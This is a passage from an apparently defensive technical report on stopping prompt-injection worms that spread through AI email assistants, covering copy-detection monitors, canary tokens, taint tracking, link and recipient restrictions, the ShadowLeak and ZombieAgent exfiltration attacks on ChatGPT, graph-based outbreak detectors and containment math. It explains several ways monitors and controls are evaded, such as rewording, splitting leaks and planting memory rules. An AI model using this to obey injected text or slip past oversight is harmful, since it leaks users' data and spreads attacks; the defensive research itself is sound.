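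The Clinton results are more worrying, because at the default threshold the monitor flagged about one harmless draft in eight. The worm was the same as in training, so the change of mailbox must have caused the difference. One possible reason is that Cohen and colleagues put 1,500 Clinton emails into a single index, compared with 100 per Enron employee. A bigger index is more likely to contain emails similar to the one the model is answering, and harmless replies may then repeat more of the retrieved text. Many office mailboxes hold far more than 1,500 emails. A company would need to train the monitor, or at least set its threshold, on its own mail.

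These tests also strengthen the case for using METEOR alone. At the default threshold, METEOR had a lower false-positive rate than the full set of measures in all five transfer tests. Its detection rate was equal or higher in four of the tests and 0.1 percentage points lower in the fifth.

### DonkeyRail

The code repository for the 2025 conference version of this work describes a guardrail called DonkeyRail. Cohen and colleagues report that it detected every worm at a false-positive rate of 0.017 and added 7.6 to 38.3 milliseconds of latency, depending on how many documents the application retrieved. Its error rates are almost the same as the Virtual Donkey's.

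The delay is the more useful figure because the first version described it only as minimal. It is shorter than the delay that pattern rules and a classifier caused in Xing and colleagues' tests, although the hardware and texts differed. Alice would not notice even the longest delay.

Neither set of error rates shows how well the method would work against an attacker who knows about it. Cohen and colleagues state that they didn't test the Virtual Donkey against adaptive attacks. They present it as a way to make attackers work harder and don't claim that it prevents worms.

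### Quotes, forwards and templates

The method's most obvious problem is forwarded email, as in the ROUGE-L example. A forward copies the original message by design, and many people also quote the message they are answering. How often this copying causes false alarms depends on when the monitor checks the message and how it handles text that someone copied on purpose.

The Virtual Donkey checks the model's draft before the mail program adds the earlier thread, so it avoids many false alarms but misses the club's line if the mail program quotes it under Alice's reply. A monitor that checks the finished message would pick up the line, but it would also pick up every harmless quotation in the company's mail.

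A monitor could remove marked quotations and compare only the new text, but it would miss the reply in OpenAI's simplest example, because the assistant itself quoted the hostile email.

PAYL's design suggests a better solution. PAYL compared outgoing packets only with incoming packets that already looked suspicious. An email monitor could likewise raise an alarm only when a draft copies a passage that reads like an instruction to an assistant. If the overlap check flags 90% of harmless forwards, the instruction check flags 5% of harmless emails, and the two errors are independent, only 4.5% of harmless forwards would raise an alarm.

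The combined check catches less hostile text, because the text now has to look suspicious as well as reappear. Instructions that seem to address the employee, like those in the EchoLeak email, might get past the instruction check. A company could use the combined check for quotations and forwards, where copying is normal, and only the overlap check for newly written text, where copying is unusual.

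Templates cause a different kind of overlap. Support staff send the same paragraphs to many customers, and most companies add a standard signature or legal notice. Half of each Enron index consisted of emails that the employee had sent, so a new draft could easily match an old one. Before comparing messages, the monitor can remove standard text that the company has approved.

A monitor that ignores Alice's sent mail would fail to detect a hostile passage that her assistant copies from it. Once the assistant has copied the passage into one email, that email joins the index too, and the assistant can later retrieve it and copy the passage again.

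### Canary strings

Another way to avoid accidental matches is to mark the input. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) presents CanaryRAG, which inserts random strings called canary tokens into the retrieved text and checks for them in the output as the model writes. The idea comes from stack canaries, values that a program places in memory to detect when an attack has overwritten them. Because the tokens are random, one will almost never appear in a draft unless the model copied it from the retrieved text, so a shared signature or a common phrase wouldn't set off an alarm.

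CanaryRAG is designed to stop users from extracting a company's private documents through a chatbot, so its results don't measure how well it would stop a worm. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* reports better protection against extraction than any earlier defence, with negligible effect on delay and answer quality. It also reports that CanaryRAG remains effective against attackers who know about the tokens. Developers can add it to an existing application without retraining the model.

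For email, a canary token would reveal that the assistant had copied a retrieved message and could identify which one, which would help an investigator. But it would also flag a message that Alice had asked the assistant to forward. The position of the tokens would matter too, because a model that copied only the line about tulips might leave out a token at the top of the email. Since the tokens go into retrieved text, the developer would have to add them separately to new mail that the assistant reads directly.

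### Reworded text

All of these methods depend on copied words, so they work less well when agents reword the hostile text, as happened in *AgentWorm*. METEOR tolerates some rewording because it can match related words, but rewording breaks up most of the longer runs of words that BLEU matches. Some keywords in *AgentWorm* survived the first transmission, so a word-based measure might catch some reworded copies early in a chain. After several rewordings, or a translation, too little overlap may remain for these methods to detect.

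The Virtual Donkey's results don't show how much rewording it could tolerate. The jailbreaks and payloads in the transfer tests were new to the monitor, but each one still included an instruction to copy its text. The high detection rates show that the monitor can recognise copies of many different texts, but the tests didn't cover paraphrasing.

A monitor could instead compare meanings, using the same kind of software that turns emails into numbers for retrieval. But a good reply is usually about the same thing as the email it answers, and retrieval chooses emails because they are close in meaning to the task. An ordinary draft will therefore be close in meaning to most of the model's input, so a high similarity score would be normal.

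TrustRAG, a defence against poisoned documents, compares the retrieved texts with one another rather than with the output. According to *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), it groups them by similarity of meaning and ROUGE, then removes groups that seem malicious. This could help if several hostile emails with similar wording reached the same mailbox, as might happen late in an outbreak, but the first to arrive would have no others to be grouped with.

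Comparing requests seems more promising than comparing whole messages. The monitor would pick out any sentence in the draft that tells the reader to do something and check whether an email in the input made the same request of the assistant. It would ignore a sentence in Alice's reply that repeats the club's statement that the meeting is on Tuesday, but flag one that asks Bob's assistant to mention tulips. A language model could probably make this comparison, but it would have the same drawbacks as any other judge.

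### Links and files

The comparison also misses pointers, because the copied text is exact but very short. If Alice's 80-word reply includes the address of a page that holds the hostile text, but not the text itself, the address barely changes the BLEU, METEOR or ROUGE-L score. The monitor should therefore extract links and add-on package names and compare them separately. Exact matching suits them well, since an address with a wrong character usually stops working.

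A match is still weak evidence. Alice may want Bob to have the link to the club's programme, and people often pass on such links. The monitor can narrow the search to links that came from outside the company and that the user didn't mention in the request. It then has to check the pages those links open.

Files need to be compared later, once the attachment is finished. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the attacker's service added the hostile text after the assistant had written the file, so a monitor that checked only the model's output would find nothing. If the assistant had earlier read the same text in another file, comparing that file with the finished attachment could reveal the shared passage. This monitor would need a record of the files the assistant had read, perhaps going back weeks, and would have the same storage problem as PAYL.

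## Tracking where text came from and restricting what may be sent

Rewording can hide hostile text from a monitor that compares wording, but it doesn't change where the text came from or what the agent does after reading it. Some defences therefore record which content came from outsiders and limit what an agent may do once it has read any.

### Labels that the model reads

LLM Tagging is the simplest defence of this kind. Lee and Tiwari proposed it alongside their self-replicating attack on teams of agents. It puts an agent's name at the start of everything the agent writes, so the next agent can tell the text didn't come from the user. The tag marks the whole response, whether or not any of it is hostile.

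Tagging alone reduced the attack's success rate by only 5%. Lee and Tiwari weren't surprised, because a model can follow the instructions in a text even when the text is tagged as an email. Tagging worked much better when they combined it with existing defences that also change the model's input.

| Defence combined with tagging | What it does | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Inserts a special symbol to distinguish agents' text from the user's | 0% |
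| Instruction defence | Tells the model never to modify the user's instructions | 3% |
| Sandwich | Puts the user's instructions around earlier agents' responses | 16% |

None of these defences worked well without tagging. Marking, the best of them, stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded once Lee and Tiwari adapted the attack to it. The combination's perfect score may be just as fragile, because Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand and warn that attacks generated by an algorithm can get past such defences.

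*Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) tested a similar idea on GPT-5.4, and the results were also discouraging. The defence marked as untrusted every file that an add-on skill had created or changed, and asked the agent to check the contents against the user's request before acting on them. The attack's success rate fell from 84.3% to 59.1%, but the agent's pass rate on 72 tasks without an attack also fell, from 86.7% to 56.3%. These results are a good reason to have software outside the model enforce the labels.

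### How RTW-A breaks the chain

Taint is a label marking content as coming from, or influenced by, an untrusted source. Zha and Wang designed RTW-A, their taint-tracking defence, to stop worms that save themselves in an agent's files, as their own worm did. Such a worm needs three events to happen in order:

tainted write → exposed read → high-risk action

Suppose Alice's assistant saves the club's line about tulips in its task list (the tainted write). The next morning the runtime, the software that runs the agent, loads the task list into the model's input (the exposed read). The model then emails the line to Bob (the high-risk action). The assistant is normally allowed to take each of these steps, and days can pass between them, so a monitor that checks each session separately could miss the connection.

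A read counts as exposed if it puts a file's contents, or a free-text summary of them, into the model's input. High-risk actions include sending messages to other agents or outside systems, running commands, and writing to memory or to files that load automatically.

The runtime applies four main rules:

1. Anything from an outside source is tainted. Once the model has read tainted text, everything it writes is tainted too. The label stays with a file between sessions.
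2. A model that still has permission for high-risk actions may not read a tainted file. An ordinary program may open the file if it reports back only something limited, such as an error code.
3. The model may read outside text that it can't avoid, such as a new email, but it then counts as contaminated. The runtime denies it any high-risk action or asks for approval.
4. The model can't remove a taint label. Only an outside process can, such as a fixed validation program or explicit approval.

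Two further rules protect files that load automatically. A running agent can't change the files that define its identity and policies. A note can enter its trusted long-term memory only if it fits a fixed format, which excludes free-form instructions.

None of these rules requires the model to recognise an attack. A hostile email can still lead the model to propose sending a message, but the runtime controls whether it goes out.

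### The theorem and its proof

Zha and Wang's theorem states that if the runtime intercepts every exposed read, keeps its taint labels, and restricts contaminated models, no attacker-controlled text can complete the chain, however many agents or files it passes through.

In the first case, the text is already in a file. An earlier tainted write must have put it there, so the file carries a taint label. When the agent tries to load the file, the runtime blocks it, and the text never reaches the model. The text may have passed through several files before this one, but the taint label carries over each time.

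In the second case, the text arrives from outside, for example in a new email. The runtime had no earlier write to detect, so the model reads the text and becomes contaminated. The runtime then denies any high-risk action that would save the text or send it on. Anything else the model writes is tainted, so a later attempt to read it falls under the first case or contaminates the model again.

The argument is sound, but its conclusion follows mostly from the rules themselves. If a model can't send anything after reading untrusted text, untrusted text can't make it send anything. The third rule would be enough by itself, since a tainted file is also untrusted text. The second rule is still useful in practice because it keeps tainted files away from a model that needs to send messages.

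The proof also assumes that the runtime denies the action, but the third rule lets it ask for approval instead. If Alice approves a reply without noticing the line about tulips, the line reaches Bob.

### Missed reads and lost labels

Intercepting every read is hard. *MCPHunt* (2026) tested a guard that tracked marked data and blocked agents from writing it where it shouldn't go. In runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the guard stopped all spread on eight of nine routes. On the ninth, from the web browser to local files, data still spread in 46.2% of cases because it had also entered through fetched web content, which the guard didn't treat as a source of taint.

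Labels can also disappear when an agent summarises what it has read. For example, it might turn an outsider's email into a memory note that reads like something its user once said. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), small open models lost the outside origin this way 96–100% of the time on AgentDojo, even where few direct attacks succeeded. Filtering the notes by their wording worked no better than no defence. A check that used a separate record of each note's origin allowed no unauthorised actions.

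The label must therefore depend on a note's sources. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), a note is only as trusted as the least trusted text that went into it. Its status can rise only if several independent trusted parties endorse it or the user authorises the specific action. *PerMIT* (2026) adds that repetition doesn't count as independent endorsement. This matters during an outbreak because the same text may arrive from several colleagues' assistants.

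Trusted tools can also hide where text came from. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a memory system that ranks sources by trust, which led it to reject a false statement from the web. When the same statement came through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data, the system accepted it every time. Tracing the statement to its real origin reduced the attack's success to zero. But the ranking also made the system reject a true correction from a low-trust source. An office assistant would often face this problem, since much useful news comes from outsiders. The paper's tests were controlled demonstrations on synthetic data.

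*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) carried taint across messages between agents in a small testbed, but it doesn't cover cases where an agent paraphrases a hostile instruction in its output. It suggests tainting everything an agent writes after reading tainted text, which is RTW-A's first rule. No narrower rule seems safe, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced its answer.

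### Can the assistant still answer Bob?

Bob's email is outside text, so reading it contaminates Alice's assistant. Replying is a high-risk action, so RTW-A, taken literally, would prevent the assistant from answering any outside email unless somebody approved the reply.

Zha and Wang nevertheless report that RTW-A blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated without disrupting authorised work such as reading files, updating memory and sending messages. The messages may have been allowed because the agents were answering their owners, whom the frameworks trust, or because a person approved them. Zha and Wang tested the defence on only one of their three frameworks and give no task completion rates. They are also withholding the delay measurements and the policy tables, which a reader would need to check which messages the runtime allowed. The claim is plausible for an agent that mostly talks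 to its owner, but much less so for one that answers mail from strangers.

Other researchers have measured the cost of a similar rule. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, added taint tracking to a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo. Their simple version taints the whole conversation as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, then blocks actions that the policy reserves for trusted conversations. Their more elaborate version, Fides, tries to keep the conversation clean by hiding untrusted text from the main model. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to send Bob a summary of her three latest emails:

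1. The assistant fetches the emails. Fides stores their untrusted parts in variables and shows the main model only the variables' names.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes a summary. Fides stores this in another variable.
3. The main model tells the mail tool to send that variable to Bob. It hasn't read the emails, so they can't have influenced its choice of action or recipient.

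These are the shares of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Type of task | No tracking | Simple taint rule | Fides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace, including email | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The simple rule halved the completion rate for workspace tasks and cut it to nearly zero for Slack tasks. It did not lower the rate for travel tasks, where the policy let the agent use many tools after reading untrusted text. Fides recovered much of the loss elsewhere. Some of its remaining failures came from GPT-4o confusing the variables, which a stronger model should do less often. With OpenAI's o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks.

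A better model won't fix every failure, because in some tasks the contents of an email determine what the agent should do next. If Alice asks her assistant to add any meeting requests to her calendar, the main model's next step depends on whether there are any. Fides can limit the second model's output to yes or no, which is too little information to carry an attacker's instructions. This works less well when the next step could be almost anything. About 43% of the Slack tasks depended on such data, compared with only 5% of the workspace tasks.

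With the policies switched on, Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks, compared with 152 against the unprotected agent. However, they excluded attacks that only altered a message's text, which is how hostile text spreads. Fides can let outside text into the body of an email as long as the main model chose the recipient without reading that text. The club's line could make the second model copy it into the summary, and Fides would deliver it to Bob. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email can manipulate the second model, and they suggest a stricter policy that also requires a trusted message body, but that policy would block the summary Alice asked for. A company could instead keep Fides's ordinary policy, compare each outgoing message with the stored emails, and delay only those that contain copied passages.

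### Turning permissions off

A company could also simply take permissions away from its agents. Zha and Wang tried this in one of their frameworks.

| Permissions removed | Did the infection persist? | Did it spread to another agent? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Messaging | Yes | No |
| Writing files | No | Yes |
| Both | No | No |

Disabling messaging stopped the worm from spreading but left its text in the agent's files. If an administrator does this in an emergency and turns messaging back on without cleaning those files, the agent may start spreading the text again. Disabling file writing kept the text out of the files but did not stop the worm from spreading, because an agent can pass on a message without saving it. Removing both permissions stopped the worm completely, but Zha and Wang note that it also stopped the agent's legitimate work. They give only yes-or-no results,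 without the number of trials.

### Approved destinations

A narrower restriction is to let agents send data only to approved destinations. This would remove the upload route in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, but agents could still send sensitive content to an approved destination. In a small pilot in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, a control that permitted legitimate uploads also let sensitive content through in both attacks that used the permitted channel. Adding a check for complete matching lines blocked both leaks, and the agent still completed all eight harmless tasks. This check probably wouldn't catch a paraphrase.

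Links and images need a separate check, because a request for a web address can carry private data to an attacker, as in the attack on Superhuman's mail assistant. Willison (2024) explains that Slack and Discord fetch any link in a chat to show a preview, so a link that an agent posts can leak data as soon as it appears, even if the user doesn't click on it. PromptArmor, a security company, reports that Telegram also does this and that OpenClaw is exposed there by default. Developers can turn off previews for messages that their software posts to Slack, which seems an easy precaution.

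*Silent Egress* (2026) measured the risk from automatic previews on a local test system. The attacker caused an unwanted network request about 89% of the time, while the assistant's visible answer remained harmless. Checks on that answer missed 95% of the successful attacks, so a monitor has to inspect the requests themselves. It should preferably also add up what an agent sends over time, because an attacker could get past a monitor that checks each request separately by splitting the data among several. Splitting made the leak much less reliable in these tests.

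### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Two attacks on ChatGPT, both discovered by the security company Radware, show that when a company closes outbound paths one at a time, attackers can use those still open. In the first, the Deep Research agent leaked Gmail data by putting it into a web address and opening that address. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, OpenAI already restricted the addresses from which ChatGPT could display images, but Radware saw no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open with its browsing tool.

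Radware reports that the final version of its attack worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that a version of the attack worked 50% of the time. The email's wording or the test conditions may explain the difference, but either rate would be high enough for an attacker. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August.

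OpenAI then restricted ChatGPT to opening links exactly as supplied, so it could no longer add private data to a web address. ChatGPT could still open links to an attacker's server, and Radware's *ZombieAgent* exploited this by supplying many ready-made links. ChatGPT didn't change any of them, but its choice of which links to open revealed the data.

ZombieAgent also found a gap in how OpenAI separated ChatGPT's memory from its connectors, which link it to services such as Gmail. ChatGPT couldn't use a connector and then its memory in the same chat, but it could use its memory first and then a connector. A hostile file that the user shared could therefore plant a rule in memory. In later chats, ChatGPT would read the rule, open the attacker's email through the Gmail connector and follow the instructions there. RTW-A looks for this sequence of a tainted write, a later read and a high-risk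 action. A taint label on the memory entry would have applied regardless of which feature ChatGPT used first.

The attack could also spread. ChatGPT collected email addresses from the victim's inbox and leaked them to the attacker's server, which sent the same hostile email to each address. ChatGPT never copied the hostile text and the victim's account sent no mail, so comparing the victim's outgoing messages with earlier mail would not detect this. Blocking the leak would stop the spread, because the server would have no addresses from the inbox to email. Radware reported these flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December.

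### Checking the exact link

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a stricter rule. ChatGPT opens a link automatically only if a separate web crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has found is unlikely to contain a user's private data. If the crawler hasn't found the address, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI prefers this to a list of trusted sites because many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere. A short list would also cause so many warnings that people might learn to ignore them.

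The rule covers only data in the address, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it makes a page's contents safe. A choice between several public addresses might still reveal a little, as the choice of links did in ZombieAgent. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, concludes that attacks have become more complex but that the problem isn't solved. The restrictions on fetching links in Anthropic's Claude had impressed Willison, but he reports that the researcher Ayush Paul found a hole in them in 2026.

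Some evidence suggests that products can resist attacks better than their underlying models. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested whether outside content could make an agent reveal a secret. A model used through the API leaked it in up to 100% of trials, while ChatGPT leaked it in none of 48 valid trials. The researchers couldn't see inside ChatGPT, so the results don't show whether the link rule or some other safeguard explains the difference.

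### New recipients

An email monitor needs to check recipients as well as links. It can hold any message to an address the user has never written to. This would catch an agent sending private files to a stranger, but it wouldn't do much to stop adversarial content from spreading between existing contacts. Greshake's assistant mailed people already in the address book, and Bob is one of Alice's regular contacts. Limiting how many messages an agent sends may slow an outbreak, but it wouldn't stop an individual malicious message sent within the limit.

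Costa and colleagues describe a more precise check that labels each item with the people who may read it, such as an email's sender and recipients. A draft based on several emails may go only to people who may read all of them. If one email went to Alice, Bob and Carol and another to Alice, Bob and Dan, a draft based on both could go to Alice and Bob but not to Carol or Dan.

This check would stop the club's line from reaching Bob unless he had received the newsletter too. It would also stop Alice's assistant from telling Bob anything else in the newsletter, including the meeting date. The policy could make an exception when Alice asks for the message and no untrusted text has influenced that decision. But an exception for the whole message would let the line through along with the date.

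### Showing the user what will go out

In cases like this, the application can ask Alice before sending anything. Her approval is useful only if she sees what she is approving. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) points out that many agents ask for permission to use a tool, such as web search, and then let every request through. Interfaces also tend to shorten web addresses, which can hide the part that contains private data. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, it either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

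When an application asks a user to approve an email, it should show every recipient and the finished message, including attachments, quoted mail, full link addresses and any text that the formatting would hide. The application must send exactly that version, because the approval doesn't cover anything the agent or the mail program adds afterwards.

Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests cause confirmation fatigue, and an assistant under RTW-A would have to ask about nearly every reply to outside mail. With taint labels, the application could ask only when a draft contains an outsider's text that the recipient hasn't already seen, and could highlight that text to make the request easier to judge. Alice would then see the line about tulips marked as coming from the gardening club, which is much easier to notice than an unmarked sentence at the bottom of a long email.

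## Spotting and containing spread across many agents

Alice can reject a draft that contains a stray line about tulips, but she can't tell that forty of her colleagues' assistants have drafted the same line since Monday. A company can see this by collecting events from all its agents in one place. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which proposes monitors for conversations between agents, notes that some threats, such as sudden bursts of activity, are visible only across a sequence of messages.

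### Signals that no single message shows

The most direct sign of an outbreak is similar text in many mailboxes. Sumeet Singh, Cristian Estan, George Varghese and Stefan Savage used a similar sign to detect network worms in the early 2000s. Their method, content sifting, flags a string of bytes that recurs often and travels between many senders and many receivers. Counting senders helps distinguish self-replicating text, which gains a new sender with every agent it affects, from a newsletter, which has many recipients but only one sender.

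To apply this to email, a monitor can cut each message into short overlapping runs of words and compute a number, called a fingerprint, from the text of each run. It stores these fingerprints and counts how many senders and recipients share each one. Here too, the monitor has to ignore approved standard text such as legal notices.

The order of events gives further evidence. An assistant reading a passage and then sending it once means little, since Alice may be forwarding it to Bob. It is much less common for Bob's assistant to then send it to Carol, and for Carol's assistant to send it on again.

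An affected agent may also write to many new recipients. In 2002, Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, proposed a defence against computer worms based on similar behaviour. A computer normally connects to few machines that it hasn't contacted recently, while a worm tries as many as it can. Williamson's throttle let connections to recent contacts through immediately and put the others in a queue, which released about one per second. Ordinary users would hardly notice the delay, but a fast worm would slow down sharply, and its growing queue would reveal the infected machine.

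Email would need a much lower limit, perhaps a few new recipients an hour. An outbreak could still spread between existing contacts, or grow without any one agent exceeding the limit. If fifty assistants each write to two new people in a day, none of them looks unusual, but the company as a whole has 100 new pairs of correspondents. Growth may also be steady. In the large groups simulated in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the attack reached about one new assistant every two time steps, so an alarm triggered only by explosive growth might never go off.

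Calls from unrelated agents to the same outside address are another sign, as with the uploads in that study. Most shared addresses belong to search engines and other popular services, so the monitor should give more weight to an address that nobody in the company had contacted until recently, especially if the agents calling it have no project in common.

### Joining events into a graph

A graph makes these signals easier to combine. Its nodes are agents, files and outside addresses, and its edges are events with a time attached, such as reading a message or sending one. The monitor links a send to an earlier read if the same agent did both and the two texts share a passage, a link or a file. The gardening club's line might produce these events:

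| Time | Event | Link to an earlier event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Alice's assistant reads the club's email | None |
| Thursday 14:00 | Alice's assistant sends a reply to Bob | Shares a line with the club's email |
| Thursday 14:05 | Bob's assistant reads the reply | Same message |
| Friday 10:00 | Bob's assistant sends a note to Carol | Shares a line with Alice's reply |

A simple way to score a passage is to count the agents that sent it after reading it. The tulip line scores 2. A newsletter with 300 readers scores 0 if none of them forwards it. The monitor can add points for new recipients or an unfamiliar address. A meeting agenda that two people deliberately forwarded would also score 2, so the company needs to know how high harmless passages score in its own mail.

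If agents reword the text, the monitor could instead link each sent message to everything in the model's input when the agent wrote it. But if that input always includes ten emails, a message has ten possible sources one step back and up to 1,000 three steps back. Taint labels can narrow the search to text that came from outsiders.

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) monitors an email assistant made up of three agents, which classify incoming mail, summarise it and write replies. It uses a graph to map the routes a message may take through the agents and their tools, then compares each actual route with a library of known attack routes. The researchers considered treating every unexpected route as an attack but decided this would cause too many false positives.

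In both attack scenarios that He and colleagues tested, the hostile email followed a route that harmless mail can also take. The monitor therefore had to check what happened along it, such as whether the reply copied text from the email or went to an unauthorised address. If a route looks suspicious but the first check finds nothing wrong, the monitor checks again with a stricter threshold and then refers the case to a person. They report that it detected both attacks, but they generated the traffic themselves and give no detection or false-positive rates, so the results demonstrate the method without measuring its accuracy.

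### Detectors that learn from the graph

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on conversations in which some agents were attackers. After each round of messages, software turns each agent's text into numbers. A graph neural network, a model that combines information from connected nodes, then uses each agent's text and that of its neighbours to estimate the probability that the agent is under attack. G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of agents it flags as risky, so they can still receive messages but can't send any.

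The researchers trained G-Safeguard on groups of eight agents and applied it to groups of up to 80 without retraining. In a group of 65, 51% of agents gave wrong or malicious answers after three rounds without G-Safeguard, and 12% did with it. But when the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and the attack came through a tool, a larger share of agents misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network layouts (24–29% compared with 17–26%).

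Wang and colleagues mainly report G-Safeguard's accuracy in recognising attackers, which was mostly above 75% in one set of tests and above 80% in another. Accuracy combines missed attackers with harmless agents wrongly cut off, and it can be high even for a useless detector. If three agents in eight are attackers, a detector that never flags any agent is 62.5% accurate.

*BlindGuard* (2025) presents a detector that, unlike G-Safeguard, doesn't need labelled examples of attacks. It looks for agents that behave abnormally, then cuts their links. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) instead examines the activations of each agent's model at every step.

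Three other detectors from 2026 change what happens after detection or when it takes place:

- INFA-Guard, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-Guard*, distinguishes the original attackers from agents they have affected. It replaces the attackers and corrects the affected agents' replies. It also uses the fact that an agent can be affected only through a neighbour, so an affected agent with no suspicious neighbours suggests that the detector has made a mistake or missed someone.
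- PropGuard, from Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, traces harmful messages back to their source and repairs the damage from there.
- SAIGuard, from Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, works before delivery. It simulates how a message would affect the whole group and blocks or regenerates the message if the result differs too much from normal traffic.

In a six-agent pilot test for SAIGuard, a tool attack changed no single agent's state by more than 3%, but it changed the group's state by 52%. This result supports examining agents as a group, although it comes from only one small experiment.

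All three studies compared their detector with G-Safeguard. The figures below are average attack success rates with GPT-4o-mini. In the first two studies, the rate is the share of agents that ended up misbehaving.

| Study | No defence | G-Safeguard | The study's own detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 45% | 17% | 11% |
| Yan and colleagues | 42% | 23% | 10% |
| Shi and colleagues | 35% | 17% | 5% |

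In each study, the developers' own detector did best, which isn't surprising because they also chose the tests. INFA-Guard's average rose from 11% to 20% when Yan and colleagues tested it on a somewhat different set of tasks.

Shi and colleagues give the most information about false alarms. On one type of attack, SAIGuard had a detection rate of 99.0% and a precision of 98.4%. Their tests used three attacks in a group of eight agents. If three in eight messages were hostile, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 1%. At that rate, precision would be far lower in an office where almost all mail is harmless.

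None of these tests used real mail or chat traffic. In most, a small group of agents discussed a shared exam question or maths problem for a few rounds, and an agent that argued for a wrong answer stood out. Office assistants work on unrelated tasks, exchange messages days apart and often write to people outside the company. The published rates therefore probably won't hold for email, though the designs may still be usable there.

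### When an outbreak dies out

A monitor doesn't need to stop every hostile message to end an outbreak. Suppose that one affected agent would infect *b* others if nobody intervened. The company monitors a share *c* of its agents, and the monitor stops a share *d* of the transmissions from those agents. On average, it prevents *bcd* of the *b* infections, which leaves

R = b − bcd = b(1 − cd)

R is the average number of agents that each affected agent infects. The outbreak shrinks from one generation to the next if R is below 1, which requires *cd* to be greater than 1 − 1/*b*.

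With *b* = 20, the estimate from Cohen and colleagues, *cd* must exceed 0.95:

| Agents monitored (*c*) | Transmissions stopped (*d*) | R |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 2.0 |
| 100% | 95% | 1.0 |
| 100% | 98% | 0.4 |
| 95% | 98% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 100% | 2.0 |

If a tenth of the agents are unmonitored, even a perfect monitor can't stop the outbreak, because each affected unmonitored agent infects 20 others, two of which are also unmonitored. Checking incoming mail as well would protect the monitored agents, but the text could keep spreading among the rest. Finding the agents that employees have connected to their mailboxes without telling anyone may do more good than improving the detector.

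Text that spreads slowly is much easier to contain. In the large groups studied in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each assistant affected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. Stopping 53% of transmissions would bring even the higher figure below 1.

R should preferably be well below 1. An outbreak that starts with one agent affects 1 ÷ (1 − R) agents on average before it ends. That is fewer than two agents when R is 0.4, but ten when R is 0.9.

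#### What the formula assumes

The formula treats each transmission as a single attempt, but an affected agent may contact the same target repeatedly. If a monitor detects each attempt with probability 0.98 and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. If *b* = 20 and every message that gets through infects its target, three attempts per target would raise R from 0.4 to about 1.2. After blocking one attempt, the monitor should therefore stop that agent from sending anything else.

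Attempts may not be independent, because a monitor will usually classify ten identical messages the same way and let through either all of them or none. A monitor that catches 98% of attack texts may therefore miss every copy of the other 2%, and R for an outbreak of one of those texts would be close to 20. Signals from many mailboxes are useful here because they don't depend on recognising the text as hostile.

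The formula also assumes there are always more clean agents to infect. In reality, R falls as they run out. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, it eventually dropped below 1 without any defence, but by then the attack had reached most of the assistants.

Finally, the formula treats all agents as equally likely to spread the text. In that study, each of the three biggest spreaders was the assistant whose files the most others read. The most active fifth of assistants caused 69% of onward infections. If a company could identify them in advance, a perfect monitor on those assistants alone would reduce an R of 2.1 to roughly 0.65. The same monitor would lower R much less if placed on the fifth that write the fewest files. A company that can monitor only some agents should start with those that send the most messages and share the most widely read files.

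#### How quickly the company has to act

An affected agent that stops sending early infects fewer others. If it would infect 20 agents at a steady rate over three days, it infects one every 3.6 hours. Without a monitor, the company would have to stop each affected agent within 3.6 hours to keep R, the average number of agents each one infects, below 1. If the 20 infections took only one day, it would have 1.2 hours. A monitor that stopped 80% of transmissions would give the company five times as long, which is 18 hours in the first case and 6 in the second. An imperfect monitor can therefore be enough if the company responds quickly to its alarms.

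### Containing an outbreak

The order of the response matters because some steps destroy information that others need.

1. **Hold queued messages.** Messages already waiting in the mail system will go out even if the company switches the agents off. The monitor can hold them automatically, since the company can release them later if the alarm was false.
2. **Suspend sending.** The company should withdraw the agents' permission to send mail, post in chats and upload files, and pause their scheduled tasks. It can start with agents that have read or sent the suspicious text, and extend the suspension if new cases appear elsewhere. Suspending every assistant in the company is costly, so a person should probably make that decision.
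3. **Preserve logs.** Investigators need the messages, the model inputs, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and copies of each agent's memory. Cleaning first could erase the only record of who received the text.
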